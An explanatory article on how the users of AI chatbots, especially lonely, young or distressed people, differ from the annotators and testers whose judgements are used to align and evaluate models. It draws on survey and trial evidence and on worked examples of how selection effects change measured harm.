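# How the users of AI chatbots differ from the people the models were aligned and tested on

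## What does it mean for a product's users to differ from the people its model was aligned on?

An AI chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which a developer first trains to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. A model trained only this way is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia. Developers therefore train the model further to answer the question, keep a suitable tone and refuse dangerous requests. This further training is the main part of what developers call alignment.

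Much of the data used to align and test a model comes from paid annotators who judge its replies, testers who try to provoke bad ones, and volunteers who take part in studies. The people who use the released product are a different group. They select themselves, because of the product's name, its advertising, its price or some need of their own. An app sold as a friend, for example, may well attract lonelier people than an app sold as a writing aid.

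The *source population* is the people whose judgements or behaviour are used to align and test a model. The *user population* is the people who use a given product, counted by person unless stated otherwise. A *selection effect* is a difference between two groups caused by how people came to be in them. Researchers on AI evaluation have begun to borrow these ideas from survey statistics. For example, *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) treats human ratings as data from a source population and warns that measured performance can shift when the raters in a laboratory differ from those in deployment.

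### Where people enter alignment and testing

The classic alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps in Lambert's account. Developers train a model to follow instructions, use human preferences to build a second model that scores replies, and then adjust the first model until its replies score well.

*Preference data* are records of which of several replies people judged better. Typically, an annotator reads a prompt and two candidate replies, then marks which is better and by how much. The annotators for the most popular chatbots are now "professional workforces", many of them hired through data vendors, and Lambert considers the collection of this data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process. He lists, among other open questions, who provides the data and whether preferences expressed at work hold for the eventual users.

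From these records developers fit a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to the annotators' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, each reply has an even chance of being chosen. If r_A is higher by 2, A is chosen about 88% of the time. The formula has no term for the person choosing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, Liu, Shi and Sun point out that the formula is based on the assumption that all annotators share one preference mechanism. If they don't, the scores can be biased and the chatbot can be a poor fit for its intended population.

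Human judgements are also expensive. Lambert estimates that one costs a dollar or more, while a judgement from a strong AI model costs less than a cent, so AI models now supply many of the judgements used in training. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic (the developer of the Claude chatbots), people write a list of principles. A model then revises its own drafts to fit them, and a model also picks the better of two replies. Annotators aren't involved in those steps, but the people who wrote the principles presumably had some kind of reader in mind. Human feedback is still central to this stage of training, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

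Testing also involves people. In *red-teaming*, people or other models deliberately try to make a model misbehave, often by asking for help with something dangerous such as a cyberattack. In an evaluation, which is more standardised, a developer runs a fixed set of prompts through the model, and a human or an AI judge scores the replies. The people involved are the red-teamers, the prompt writers and whoever decided what a good answer looks like. Anyone relying on the resulting score has to answer a question from *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026): which population or interaction process does the evaluation represent, and why is that the right one for the intended use? The answer is seldom obvious for an open-ended chatbot, because what a user types next depends on the interface, the user's own choices and the model's last reply.

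Only one channel, *user feedback*, starts with the product's own users. It includes signals such as thumbs-up ratings, continued use and return visits. Some companies train on such ratings, and others use them only to compare models.

### Vulnerability as a state

A *vulnerable user* is someone for whom the same response carries a higher risk of harm than for other users, because of age, isolation, illness, crisis or lack of resources. For example, a strict meal plan that would be ordinary advice for most adults is dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder.

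In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that vulnerability changes with circumstances and is not a permanent label for certain people. A person may become vulnerable after a diagnosis, a divorce or a lost job. Someone who is hard to mislead about facts may still be highly vulnerable to emotional attachment. Xu and colleagues locate vulnerability in a combination of the user's condition, the content of the conversation, the developing relationship between user and system, and the technical setting, including memory across sessions and the framing of a chatbot as a companion. If they are right, a product's design partly determines how many of its users are vulnerable at a given moment.

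Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to rate the user's vulnerability in each of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025. The ratings ranged from none (stable, with good support) to severe (in acute crisis or imminent danger), and about one conversation in 300 was rated severe. That figure counts conversations rather than people, and each rating reflects only what shows in a single transcript, so the classifiers would miss a user in crisis who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

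Because vulnerability can come and go, the share of users who are vulnerable depends on the period measured. If every user of a product had one bad month a year, about 8% would be vulnerable in an average month, but all of them would be vulnerable at some point in the year.

Fixed traits such as age still have some importance. Xu and colleagues concede that the main risk to minors is that a chatbot shapes their expectations of relationships before they are able to question those expectations. This often leaves no sign in the conversation, and in those cases the user's age is the only warning.

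### When a difference in users becomes a difference in harm

Annotators might be left-handed more often than users, and it would make no odds. A difference between two populations matters when it lines up with a difference in risk:

expected harm = sum over groups of (group's share of users × harm rate in that group)

A group's harm rate is the proportion of its members who are harmed over a fixed period. The unit could equally be conversations or hours instead of people, as long as the shares and the rates use the same one.

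Suppose a chatbot harms 5% of vulnerable users and 0.2% of others (these numbers are invented). The developer tests it on a group in which 1% of people are vulnerable, then releases it in a product where 30% of users are.

| Group | Harm rate | Share of test pool | Contribution to average | Share of product's users | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 0.2% | 99% | 0.198% | 70% | 0.140% |
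| Vulnerable users | 5% | 1% | 0.050% | 30% | 1.500% |
| Everyone | | 100% | **0.248%** | 100% | **1.640%** |

Harm per user is about 6.6 times as high in the product as in the test, although the model is the same and the harm rates for vulnerable people and for everyone else have not changed. Vulnerable people's share of the harm also rises, from a fifth in the test pool to more than nine-tenths in the product.

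With two groups, the gap between test and product equals the difference in the vulnerable share multiplied by the difference in harm rates, which here is 0.29 × 4.8 percentage points, or about 1.39 points. If either difference is zero, there is no gap. For example, if both groups had faced a harm rate of 0.2%, the average would be 0.2% whether 1% or 90% of users were vulnerable. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) applies the same logic to medical and policy studies. If the setting, treatment and measurements are alike, a study's result will be wrong for another population only if people differ in their chance of enrolling, the treatment affects them differently, and those two things are correlated. The error can go in either direction, so a test pool with more vulnerable people than the product would overstate the danger.

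One reason harm rates might differ is *effect modification*, where the same treatment or response affects groups differently. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) come close to isolating it. They put health and finance questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had an AI judge score the safety of the replies on a seven-point scale, both for a generic user and for people with specific profiles. The score for identical replies fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge considered highly vulnerable profiles. The team did not check the judge against human experts, so it is more certain that scores fell than how far they fell.

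Harm rates can also differ because the chatbot replies differently to different users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes an audit with simulated users, some healthy and some with conditions such as depression, mania or psychosis. Both groups brought the same six kinds of intent to their conversations, but the chatbots' behaviour was significantly less concerning with the healthy users (p < 0.001). A careful reader of the transcripts could catch this sort of problem, whereas effect modification is harder to catch because it doesn't show in the wording of the reply.

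Users can also differ in what they talk about. In the Claude.ai data, Sharma and colleagues found at least a moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in fewer than 1% of those on software development. A product that draws people with troubled relationships would have the higher rate even if those people were no more fragile than anyone else. More generally, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that naturally occurring differences between instruction-training data and users' prompts are associated with worse performance after deployment.

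Observations of real users are consistent with this picture but don't establish causation. In the Claude.ai conversations, the potential for distortion rose with the user's rated vulnerability. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, found lower and more volatile emotion scores among psychologically vulnerable users than among healthy ones. But people in poor mental health would probably score lower even without a chatbot, so the comparison is better for identifying who is at risk than for measuring the companion's effect. Averages can also hide opposite effects on different people. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with higher momentary well-being for some, lower for others, and little or no difference for the rest.

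### Absent, diluted or invisible

A vulnerable group can drop out of view in three different ways, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

The group may be absent from the sample. *Positivity* is the condition that every group in the population of interest also appears in the sample. Degtiar and Rose write it as follows, where X stands for the characteristics that change the effect and S = 1 means that a person entered the study:

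if P(X = x) > 0, then P(S = 1 | X = x) > 0

A developer who recruits only adult annotators and then finds teenagers among the users has violated the positivity assumption, which requires that every kind of person in the target population could have been included in the study. In the worked example, a test pool with no vulnerable people would give a harm rate of 0.2%. Reweighting, which means counting under-represented people more heavily, cannot correct that rate because the pool has no vulnerable people to count. One standard response is to narrow the target population to the kinds of people the study did cover. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) notes that this abandons the question that motivated the study.

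*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets a stricter requirement for preference data: every kind of person needs some chance of judging every kind of text, or at least texts that share the features that matter. This requirement can easily fail when annotators write their own prompts. In the paper's example, doctors ask specialist questions and like technical answers, so the data do not show how other people would judge those answers. Similarly, a lonely annotator who asks only about recipes is counted as a lonely person in the sample but provides no information about how a chatbot should respond to loneliness.

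The second failure is dilution, in which the group is present but too small to have much effect on the average. A test on 1,000 people from the pool in the example would include ten vulnerable ones. If each has a 5% chance of being harmed, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten is harmed and the developer sees no problem. Training can dilute preferences in the same way. Suppose, again for illustration, that 70% of ordinary annotators prefer reply A while 90% of vulnerable ones prefer reply B. If vulnerable people make up 1% of the pool, 69.4% of all choices go to A. Including them shrinks the gap between the two replies' fitted scores only from 0.85 to 0.82, and the chatbot learns to give reply A to everyone. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that a model tuned to average preferences can serve some subgroups badly in this way. The data still contain information about the group, which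 a larger sample of its members, with their results reported separately, would reveal.

Finally, a test may include any number of vulnerable users and still miss the harm to them if the scorer can't recognize it. *Context-blind* evaluation scores a response without knowledge of the user's circumstances, and *context-aware* evaluation scores it with that knowledge. Kempermann and colleagues attribute the gap in their results to the context-blind judge's implicit assumption of an "average user". Suppose that such a scorer put the harm to vulnerable users at the ordinary 0.2%. The measured average for the product in the example would then be 0.2% instead of 1.64%, and recruiting more vulnerable people would not change it. Knowing the user's circumstances may not be enough either if the scorer reads one reply at a time, because each reply could pass on its own even if together they cause harm.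 Xu and colleagues trace much of the harm to the course of a relationship, in which small affirmations accumulate until a delusion becomes more coherent or human company starts to seem like too much effort.

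## Are lonely, young and distressed people over-represented among chatbot users?

The worked example above used invented figures for the share of vulnerable people, 1% of a test pool and 30% of a product's users. In most real surveys, people who talk to chatbots for company are younger, lonelier or more distressed than people who don't. This could be because lonely people are more likely to start using a chatbot, because they are more likely to keep using it, or because using it makes people lonely.

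A survey taken on a single day can't show why lonely people are over-represented among a product's users. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of a population is lonely but 40% of the product's users are. Any of three explanations would produce the same 40%. Lonely people might sign up at 2.7 times the rate of everyone else. Everyone might sign up at the same rate, but 80% of the lonely users stay and only 30% of the others do. Or lonely people might be no more likely to sign up or stay, but the product makes a quarter of its other users lonely.

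Lonely people may be over-represented among chatbot users through selection, if they are more likely to start or keep using chatbots, or through an effect of the product, if using it makes people lonelier. A developer could expose problems that affect people who are already lonely by testing with lonely recruits before release, but has to follow ordinary users for weeks or months to see whether the product makes them lonelier.

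The size of the difference is the *prevalence ratio*, which can be worked out in two ways:

prevalence ratio = group's share of users ÷ group's share of the comparison population
= rate of use within the group ÷ rate of use in the whole population

The two versions always give the same answer. In the example the ratio is 40 ÷ 20, or 2.

### Users compared with non-users

The broadest comparison is *Individual and well-being factors associated with social chatbot usage* (Latikka, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 5,663 adults in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland in autumn 2023. About 13% of the sample used a social chatbot, ranging from 8.7% in Ireland to 17.9% in Italy. Users were younger than non-users in all six countries. With other characteristics held constant, users also reported more psychological distress in all six, and more loneliness in every country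 except Finland and Ireland. Ireland had only about 51 users, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference there.

Dolan (2025), in *Scientists observe “striking” link between social AI chatbots and psychological distress*, reports that the survey asked about "chatbot friends" such as Replika, a companion app, and My AI. My AI is part of Snapchat, so some of the age difference may reflect who uses Snapchat. Although chatbot users felt worse than non-users, Dolan reports that the two groups did not differ in how often they met other people face to face.

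André Hajek and Hans-Helmut König found a similar pattern in an online survey of nearly 3,300 Germans aged 18 to 74, which Bükow (2025) describes in *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered*. People who had personal conversations with an AI tool at least once a week were significantly lonelier, more isolated and more withdrawn than people who never did. People who did so one to three times a month at most were only slightly more isolated and withdrawn. Heavier use may make people lonelier, but the same gradient would appear if the loneliest people used the tools more often or for longer.

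How researchers define a user makes a large difference. Arthur Bran Herbener and Malene Flensborg Damholdt surveyed 1,599 students at 15 Danish high schools, and 234 of them (14.6%) reported a friend-like conversation with a chatbot in the past month. When the researchers read the students' own descriptions, they found that most of these conversations were practical and only 39 students (2.4%) had used a chatbot for social conversation or emotional support, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Do chatbots fill a social void?*. Those 39 were significantly lonelier than both non-users and practical users, and felt less supported. They tended to start such conversations when they were lonely or in a low mood.

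If a survey had counted all 234 as social users, it would have misclassified five in six. If the misclassified students were no lonelier than non-users, the survey would have measured only a sixth of the true gap in loneliness. Some of the European users may have been misclassified in the same way, in which case the real differences are larger than the published ones. Herbener also warned that students interested in chatbots may have been more likely to take part, which would make the 2.4% too high.

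### Which comes first, loneliness or use?

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Repeating the survey makes it possible to test separately whether loneliness in one survey predicts chatbot use in the next and whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness.

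The study measured loneliness in two ways. The first was a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt. Isolation predicted more social use of chatbots four months later, and more use predicted more isolation after that. The second was a broader and more stable scale of social connection. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

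The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is the better supported of the two because it held on both measures. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the discrepancy by suggesting that chatbot use may change how isolated someone feels without changing their settled view of their social life. That is plausible, but the analyses were exploratory and the researchers urge caution. Folk told 404 Media that the effects in both directions were small and about equal. He also advised against calling the pattern a "spiral", since other things may have been changing in people's lives.

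*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use at any one time, a category that included asking for advice on life decisions. The researchers also asked about events such as moving house or a breakup, and none was followed by more chatbot use. An obvious upheaval is therefore less likely to explain the link, but a slow worsening of someone's health or friendships still could.

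### What happens when people are assigned to use a chatbot

A randomised trial assigns people to use a chatbot or not by chance, so differences between the groups can't be put down to who chooses to use one. The trials so far disagree, partly because they compared different things.

In the trial by MIT and OpenAI, 981 participants were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, found that these conditions had no significant effects on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition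 they were in.

That last result still reflects selection, because the trial randomly assigned the type of conversation but let participants decide how long to talk. An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), reports that participants' average daily use ranged from about one minute to almost 28. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare kinds of chatbot use but can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one. And 71.5% of the participants had never used a companion chatbot, so they are a poor sample of the people who choose to use one.

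*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the perceived effect on their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

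In the largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the number of participants at 12,365. Loneliness, depressive feelings and actual isolation all rose in the group that talked to AI, and life satisfaction fell. The AI group enjoyed the conversations, but they also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

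The Replika result and the French result can both be right. With 155 people in two groups, the Replika trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is a large effect for a few minutes of chatting a day. With 12,365 people split in half, the threshold is about 0.05. The Replika trial would probably have missed an effect that the French one could detect easily.

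There is also evidence that chatbots help. In experiments described by Knowledge at Wharton, one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. But relief right after a conversation doesn't show that someone will be less lonely a month later. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a study in which Dunn and her colleagues had first-semester university students send daily messages for two weeks to either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student. Loneliness fell by around 9% among those who messaged a student and 2% among those who messaged the chatbot. Writing one sentence a day in a journal reduced loneliness as much as the chatbot did.

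Most of these trials recruited ordinary adults or students, so they estimate a chatbot's effect on people who might never have chosen to use one. The effect on people who seek one out could be better or worse. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of Chinese college students with severe loneliness who used Replika for five months. Their loneliness fell further than that of students who relied on standard psychological support. Dunn still regards the effect on severely lonely people as unknown, and one study isn't enough to settle it.

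Together, the French trial and the surveys over time make it likely that lonely people turn to chatbots and that chatbot use makes some people slightly lonelier. When a survey taken at a single point in time finds that users are lonelier than non-users, both effects probably contribute, in unknown proportions.

### What people say they came for

Developers and researchers often ask users why they use a product, but the answers may understate how many people treat a chatbot as a companion. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), later published in Nature Human Behaviour, surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason, rather than entertainment, productivity or curiosity. But 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe their relationship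 with the chatbot in their own words. Among those who had given another main reason, 46.8% did so.

One reason for the gap is that respondents had to pick a single answer, so someone who uses a character mostly for fun and sometimes for comfort would tick "entertainment" and the comfort would go unrecorded. People may also not think of themselves as looking for company, or not like to say so. On the other hand, asking people about their "relationship" with a chatbot is likely to prompt words like "friend", and some romantic language is part of role-play. The true share of people who use Character.AI for company probably lies between 12% and 51%.

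The researchers also analysed chats that 237 participants donated. They report at least one companionship-oriented conversation for 92.9% of all donors, but for only 47.8% of donors who had named a different main use. These figures are hard to reconcile, because both could be true only if most donors had named companionship as their main use, which is very unlikely given the survey. The chats are good evidence that some people who name another main use also use chatbots for companionship, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

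People's reasons for using a chatbot can also change over time. In a Reddit community for people with AI partners, *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that more relationships grew out of productivity-focused use (6.6%) than began with users explicitly seeking one (2.3%). A sign-up question about intended use would miss most of these people.

Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to name companionship as their main use of the chatbot and disclosed more to it, but were not heavier users overall. The association was weak, since network size, age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform together explained only about 3% of the variation in who named companionship. Single people were slightly less likely to name it than people in relationships. Companionship users reported lower well-being, but a survey at one point in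 time can't show whether that came before or after they started using the chatbot.

All of this comes from volunteers on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They had to be native English-speaking adults in the United States who had used Character.AI for more than a month and tried at least three characters. Half had used it for over a year. Donating chats required a browser extension, and donors chose which chats to share.

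*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that 12.2% had first come for companionship, far fewer than had come to explore the technology. Longer sessions did not significantly predict loneliness once the analysis accounted for personality, social network and problematic use. About 18% of the sample fell into a group that used chatbots heavily but was less lonely than average.

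This is good evidence against the idea that heavy use always goes with loneliness. It is weaker evidence about who becomes a user, because everyone in the survey already was one. Adjusting for problematic use may also hide an effect. If long sessions lead to problematic use, and problematic use leads to loneliness, the adjustment removes part of what the researchers wanted to measure. Their mediation analysis found a small effect along that path.

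### Who stays

People who come to a chatbot for company can account for much of its use even when they are few. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that 9.2% of users of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, came mainly for companionship, but that they averaged more sessions and more exchanges than any other group. If they averaged three times as many sessions as everyone else (a hypothetical figure), they would account for 23% of sessions. A developer who sampled conversations at random would then encounter them about 2.5 times as often as one who sampled users.

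*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Character.AI survey, comes closest to observing who keeps using chatbots. It surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. About a quarter of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. The odds of continuing nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in how intensively people had used Character.AI at the start. Using it mainly for companionship made no significant difference.

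So there is little sign here that people who come for companionship stay longer. But the analysis of continued use did not include well-being at the start, so it doesn't show whether unhappy people stay longer. Everyone in the sample had also already been using a chatbot for a month, and many others must have quit before then.

Among the 331 who continued, the number who described the chatbot in companionship terms rose from 173 to 217. Sustained use was also associated with slightly lower well-being, mainly among people who spent less time with others in person. The researchers measured later chatbot use and in-person contact in the same survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots replaced in-person contact or made up for a lack of it.

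The follow-up also had selection bias. People with lower well-being were more likely to answer the second survey, as were single people, who made up 40.6% of the original sample and 51.9% of those who returned. In the raw data, users would therefore look lonelier a year later even if no individual had changed. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this with a statistical model of who returned, but such a model can only partly correct the bias when 63% of the participants are missing.

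### Signs of distress in one week of ChatGPT

For general-purpose assistants, the best-known figures on distress come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI worked with clinicians to define signs of distress, then estimated how often those signs appeared in real conversations.

| Signs in the conversation | Users active in a given week | Messages |
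|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the suicide row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The categories overlap, so the three percentages for users can't be added together.

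These shares are small, but 0.15% of every 100 million weekly users is 150,000 people. They are not rates of illness, because nobody examined the users, and, as with the Claude.ai ratings, they leave out distress that never shows in a conversation. OpenAI also says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide, and that a detector finds 80 of them but wrongly flags 70 other users. The measured rate would be 0.15%, and almost half of the people flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI expects its estimates to change as its methods and its users change.

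Sharma and colleagues' more recent figure for severe vulnerability on Claude.ai, about one conversation in 300, is hard to compare with these figures because its unit and definition are different.

### How large is the over-representation?

Social use of AI is now too common for its users to be an unusual group. In May 2026, 27% of online American adults had social or emotional interactions with AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. Of those, 38% agreed they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone, or about one in ten online adults. The definition of these interactions is broad, and many of the people counted were asking about health or money.

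Wide adoption limits how over-represented a group can be among a product's users. A group's rate of use can't exceed 100%, so the prevalence ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the overall rate of use. At 27% adoption the ceiling is 3.7. For the kind of use that only 2.4% of Danish students reported, it is about 41. The users of a small companion app can therefore differ from the general public much more than the users of a mainstream assistant can.

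Ratios are scarce because most studies report averages or regression coefficients instead of the share of lonely or distressed people in each group. The data allow two rough calculations, but neither is for loneliness or distress.

| Type of use | Group | Prevalence ratio | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social or emotional use of AI, US adults online | People who use AI daily | 2.4 | Frequent use is not a vulnerability |
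| Character.AI, adult US volunteers | Ages 18 to 25 | About 3 | Volunteers may be younger than the real user base |
| Companion chatbots, regular users | Lonely people | Not available | No matching measure for non-users |
| ChatGPT, one week | People showing signs of crisis | Not available | No comparison group |

In the Elon University survey, 66% of daily AI users had social or emotional interactions with AI, compared with 27% overall. Of the Character.AI volunteers, 41.8% were aged 18 to 25, an age group that makes up roughly an eighth of American adults.

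A loneliness ratio calculated from Liu and colleagues' survey would mean very little. Three of the survey's seven user profiles were lonely, and together they held 39% of participants. Dividing that share by the survey's cited estimate that a third of people in industrialised countries are lonely gives about 1.2. But the profiles were built from scores relative to the rest of the sample, so even a fairly contented group of users would have produced some "lonely" profiles.

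We can't learn about minors from the adult samples, even by reweighting them. Zhang and colleagues cite a nationally representative 2025 survey in which roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half did so at least a few times a month. With adoption that high, any subgroup's share of the teenagers who have ever tried a companion can be at most about 1.3 times its share of all teenagers. Strong selection among teenagers could therefore appear only in who uses companions heavily or for emotional support, as it did among the 39 Danish students. Child Magazines' *How do teens really use AI companions?* notes that Character.AI banned under-18s in November 2025, but we can't tell from the ban alone how many teenagers still use the app.

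## How does the way a product is presented decide who uses it?

Surveys can show that chatbot users are lonelier or younger than other people, but not what drew them to a particular product. One influence is *product positioning*, the choices of name, advertising, persona, features, price and age limit from which people learn what a product is for and who it is for. Positioning has an effect when someone first hears of a product, when they try to sign up, and each time they decide whether to come back.

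These effects multiply. Suppose that 2% of a population is vulnerable. Compared with everyone else, vulnerable people are 1.5 times as likely to find a product appealing, 1.25 times as likely to start using it if it appeals to them, and 1.4 times as likely to keep using it once they have started (all invented figures). Then:

odds of being vulnerable among users = odds in the population × 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.4

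The odds rise 2.6-fold, so about 5% of the product's users are vulnerable, although none of the three differences is large.

### From the advertisement to the habit

Advertising shapes what people expect from a chatbot. Character.AI's developer markets it as "AI that feels alive", according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) reports that Replika's developer sells it as an emotional companion, while OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a tool for tasks and cautions people against relying on it emotionally. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet has little reason to download Replika. One man in the study, who had been in what he called a virtual relationship for two years, first tried Replika "on a whim" when he was lonely after separating from his wife.

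A product's features serve some needs better than others. Replika's users can design an avatar, name it, choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner, and talk to it by voice. Replika also remembers earlier conversations. These features matter more to someone who wants a relationship than to someone looking for an answer.

On Character.AI, users create the characters, so they partly decide how the product is presented. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists children's cartoon characters and others that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. A "therapist" character is likely to attract people who want therapy, even on an app that its owner calls entertainment.

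General assistants have personas too. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily restored it and tried to make its successor, GPT-5, "warmer and friendlier".

Price and age checks determine who can use a product. Character.AI had about 139,000 paying subscribers in December 2024, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). State attorneys general have put its monthly users at more than 20 million, so fewer than one in a hundred seem to have paid, and the price can't have kept many people out.

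Character.AI's age limit probably kept out few people as well. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports the states' claim that minors used the app widely "without adequate age verification from 2022 through 2025". Of the 21.6 million US accounts created by March 2025, 2.1 million (just under 10%) had a declared age under 18. The true share is presumably higher, because children who lie about their age to open an account usually claim to be older.

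A chatbot is also available at any hour, which matters most to people who have nobody else to call. One Replika user whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed has a disability that limits her ability to leave home. She valued the chatbot's stability and thought it probably wouldn't reject her.

Notifications and follow-up questions can bring users back, and attachment can make it hard to leave. Another interviewee asked her Replika whether it should recommend that she delete the app. It replied that it wanted a week or two away, which left her "heartbroken", and she later erased the exchange from its memory. But the year-long follow-up of Character.AI users found little evidence that people who come for companionship stay longer.

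None of these examples isolates the effect of how a product is presented. A better test would be to advertise one chatbot under two descriptions, show each to a random half of the audience, and compare the people who signed up.

### Replika and ChatGPT users compared

The closest available comparison is Manoli and colleagues' survey of 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users. All had used their chatbot for at least a month and for more than three hours a week. The team recruited them through Prolific and user groups on Facebook, Reddit and Discord.

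People mostly used each product as its developer had intended. Participants ranked 16 possible roles for their chatbot, with 16 as the most important. "Friend" averaged 13.0 among Replika users and 7.2 among ChatGPT users, while "assistant" averaged 10.0 and 14.2. The users themselves differed much less than their uses did:

| Average score | ChatGPT users | Replika users | Gap in standard deviations | Significant after correction for multiple tests |
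|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 3.09 | 4.30 | 0.37 | Yes |
| Loneliness | 3.31 | 4.26 | 0.30 | No |
| Anxiety | 4.42 | 5.30 | 0.27 | No |
| Household income | 5.60 | 4.45 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Love for the chatbot | 2.44 | 6.61 | 1.31 | Yes |

Manoli and colleagues conclude that the two groups were largely similar in personality and mental health. That seems right for personality, but Replika users scored worse on all three measures of mental health. With 101 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations and less chance of detecting a smaller one, so a real difference in loneliness could easily have fallen short of statistical significance.

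The requirement of three hours a week also affects the comparison, because people who use ChatGPT that much are not typical of its users. If heavy users of any chatbot tend to be lonelier, comparing only heavy users would make the two products' audiences look more alike than they are.

The large gap in love for the chatbot could come from Replika's features or from the kind of person who chooses Replika. Replika users were also more inclined to believe that machines in general have consciousness or a spirit. That belief could be part of why they chose Replika, but two years with a virtual partner might also lead someone to it. The Replika users averaged 39 years old and the ChatGPT users 32, so a companion product doesn't always attract younger people.

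The interviews with 15 Replika users and 15 ChatGPT users show that people can come to use a product sold as an assistant for companionship. Fourteen of the Replika users came mainly for companionship, and 13 of the ChatGPT users came mainly for productivity. But about a third of the ChatGPT users had also found emotional support in it. One man first asked ChatGPT for medical information after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and gradually began to confide in it. Another turned to it when he felt isolated in a new city. Both men's use followed a change in their circumstances, not a change in how the product was presented. About half the Replika users had also added practical tasks, such as help with writing.

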